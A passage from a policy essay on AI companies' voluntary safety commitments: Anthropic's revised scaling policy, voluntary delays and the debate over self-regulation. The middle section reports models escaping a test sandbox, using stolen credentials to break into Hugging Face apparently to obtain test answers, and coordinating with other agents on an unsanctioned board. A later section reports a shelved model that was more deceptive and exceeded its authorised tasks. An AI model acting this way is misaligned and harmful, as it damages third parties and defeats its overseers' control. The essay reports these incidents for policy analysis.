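| Meta | 67% | D | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not graded | F |

The grades also cover matters such as governance and current harms, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean a broken promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several reviewers share its worries. Less alarmed reviewers might have given better grades. But anyone can check whether a company has dropped a pledge by comparing the old and new versions of its policy.

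### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

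Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic went further than the game by arguing that pausing alone could leave the public worse off, as well as costing the company money. It did make some commitments to follow its recommendations for the industry when it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same. This is close to the strategy that supports waiting in the repeated game, and it also depends on being able to see what rivals do.

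In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited the limits of its tests, which often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Rival reviewers with a week or two would probably have the same problem, and a developer could easily dispute an uncertain warning.

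*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This makes the change less of a betrayal, but it also means the original pledge was weaker than many people thought. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive gave TIME a blunter explanation, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

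Anthropic gave up the pledge before it was tested, admitting that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Its argument also holds only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. That may be true, but every developer can believe the same of itself, and if they all act on that belief, none will pause.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to set safety goals, grade itself on them, and report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. Outsiders learn more from these commitments than from the old policy, but the commitments restrict the company less. By July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, which shows how easily a company can change its own rules.

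### What a check at release would miss

A check just before release would miss some of the danger even if every member kept its promises. The clearest example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Nolan reports that the models found a previously unknown vulnerability that gave them internet access. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype and stopped its researchers from using it.

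METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

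A release check would not have prevented this, because METR and Apollo Research had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. A scheme could also cover internal use. Anthropic has taken a step toward this by including internal models in its risk reports if they pose significantly more risk than its public ones, but Anthropic itself decides which models those are.

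The break-in also happened during a safety test, and Musk's plan could add hundreds of such tests a year. Each model would stay on its developer's servers, but in a test of its hacking skills it would be acting inside the reviewer's network, so each reviewer would need an environment the model couldn't escape. OpenAI failed to provide one for its own models, and a smaller lab testing an unfamiliar model might well do worse. Participants would need common rules on containment before they started testing.

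A voluntary scheme can also fail because some companies stay outside it. In the game, if an outsider always releases early, each member earns 1 by waiting and 2 by giving up, so one determined outsider could unravel an agreement among several cautious companies. Some companies would probably stay out, since xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for its 2026 index. Chinese companies would be especially hard to include. Signing up most of the industry is not enough either. Responsible Care attracted the firms with the worst emissions, perhaps because membership improved their reputation without requiring much of them.

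Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so if a tester finds a dangerous ability a month later, it is too late to act. Users can also train the model further, so the version they run may not be the one that passed the tests.

Mistral told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everybody. Publishing the weights lets any researcher study a model for as long as they like, which is much better than two weeks of access through an interface. Problems in an open-weight model are therefore easier to find, but they are harder to fix because the developer can't make anyone install the safer version.

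### Delays that companies chose

Developers do sometimes hold back without a legal requirement, and OpenAI did so three times in the late summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

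OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

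Releasing early is not always the best choice for a developer, or OpenAI would have launched GPT-6.1 Astra. The payoffs were probably different in this case. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and another incident so soon after the break-in could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits and stricter regulation. If OpenAI expected to lose more than it would gain from an early launch, these expected losses had the same effect as a penalty above 1.

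Anthropic has also accepted some burdens voluntarily. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic says it took the precaution even when it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the burden was reasonable. Its early restrictions on Mythos are better evidence of restraint than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because Mythos mostly endangered people who weren't Anthropic's customers. But if Musk was right that no rival had released anything as good, Anthropic had less to lose by waiting.

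These cases show that developers will accept short delays, at least when a bad release would hurt them too or they have a comfortable lead. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, and the company released a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of the planned launch. A company would find it much harder to hold back a popular, well-behaved model for a year over possible misuse by a few criminals while a competitor sold a similar one. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and decided when to resume, so its restraint is weak evidence that it would accept the same decision from a rival or an industry body.

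### The case for self-regulation and the replies

The planned Standards Authority drew criticism in September. Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam, Stan reported. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). Most Americans seem to agree. According to a figure cited by Thomas, 80% of adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if this slows progress.

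Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, objected for a different reason. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but he accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" and said the real dispute was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere has commercial reasons to resist rules written by larger competitors, and Stelling and colleagues gave its safety framework their lowest score. Even so, three companies writing standards for the rest of the industry would have an obvious conflict of interest.

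Defenders of self-regulation reply that the industry is faster and better informed than a government, which is also part of Thomas's case for a supervised body. Rules written for one generation of models may need substantial changes for the next, and much of what a regulator needs to know is known only to the people who developed them.

These are good reasons to let people from the industry help write the tests, but not to make passing them optional. The companies could update the tests as often as they liked, and the law would only have to require that developers pass them.

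The best argument for voluntary arrangements is that no binding law is in sight. When Anthropic changed its policy in February, it complained that governments had moved slowly on safety and shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth. If the alternative is to do nothing for several years, even a weak scheme could help, for instance by getting companies to report incidents in a common format. Altman, who thinks some accidents are unavoidable, told a conference in September that the industry should report them openly and learn from them quickly.

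A weak voluntary scheme may make a law less likely. According to the Tuck School of Business, King's later research suggested that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the dangers of their products. If the existence of an AI standards body reassures the public, politicians will have less reason to act, even if the body does nothing useful. King and Lenox also warned that a common standard can work as a "smoke screen", because careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders once all have signed it.

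So far, the voluntary AI policies seem to have encouraged legislation more than prevented it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. California, New York and the European Union later required frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Legislators found it easier to demand what several companies were already doing. However, these laws mostly require disclosure.

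Many people inside the labs accept that voluntary restraint has limits. Amodei signed the employees' July statement asking for government help with a possible slowdown. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the labs want a neutral party to verify that they are all following the same rules. King and Lenox concluded that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing from the verdict. The Standards Authority's accredited auditors could become well informed, but under the current plan nobody outside the industry would have the power to act on their findings.
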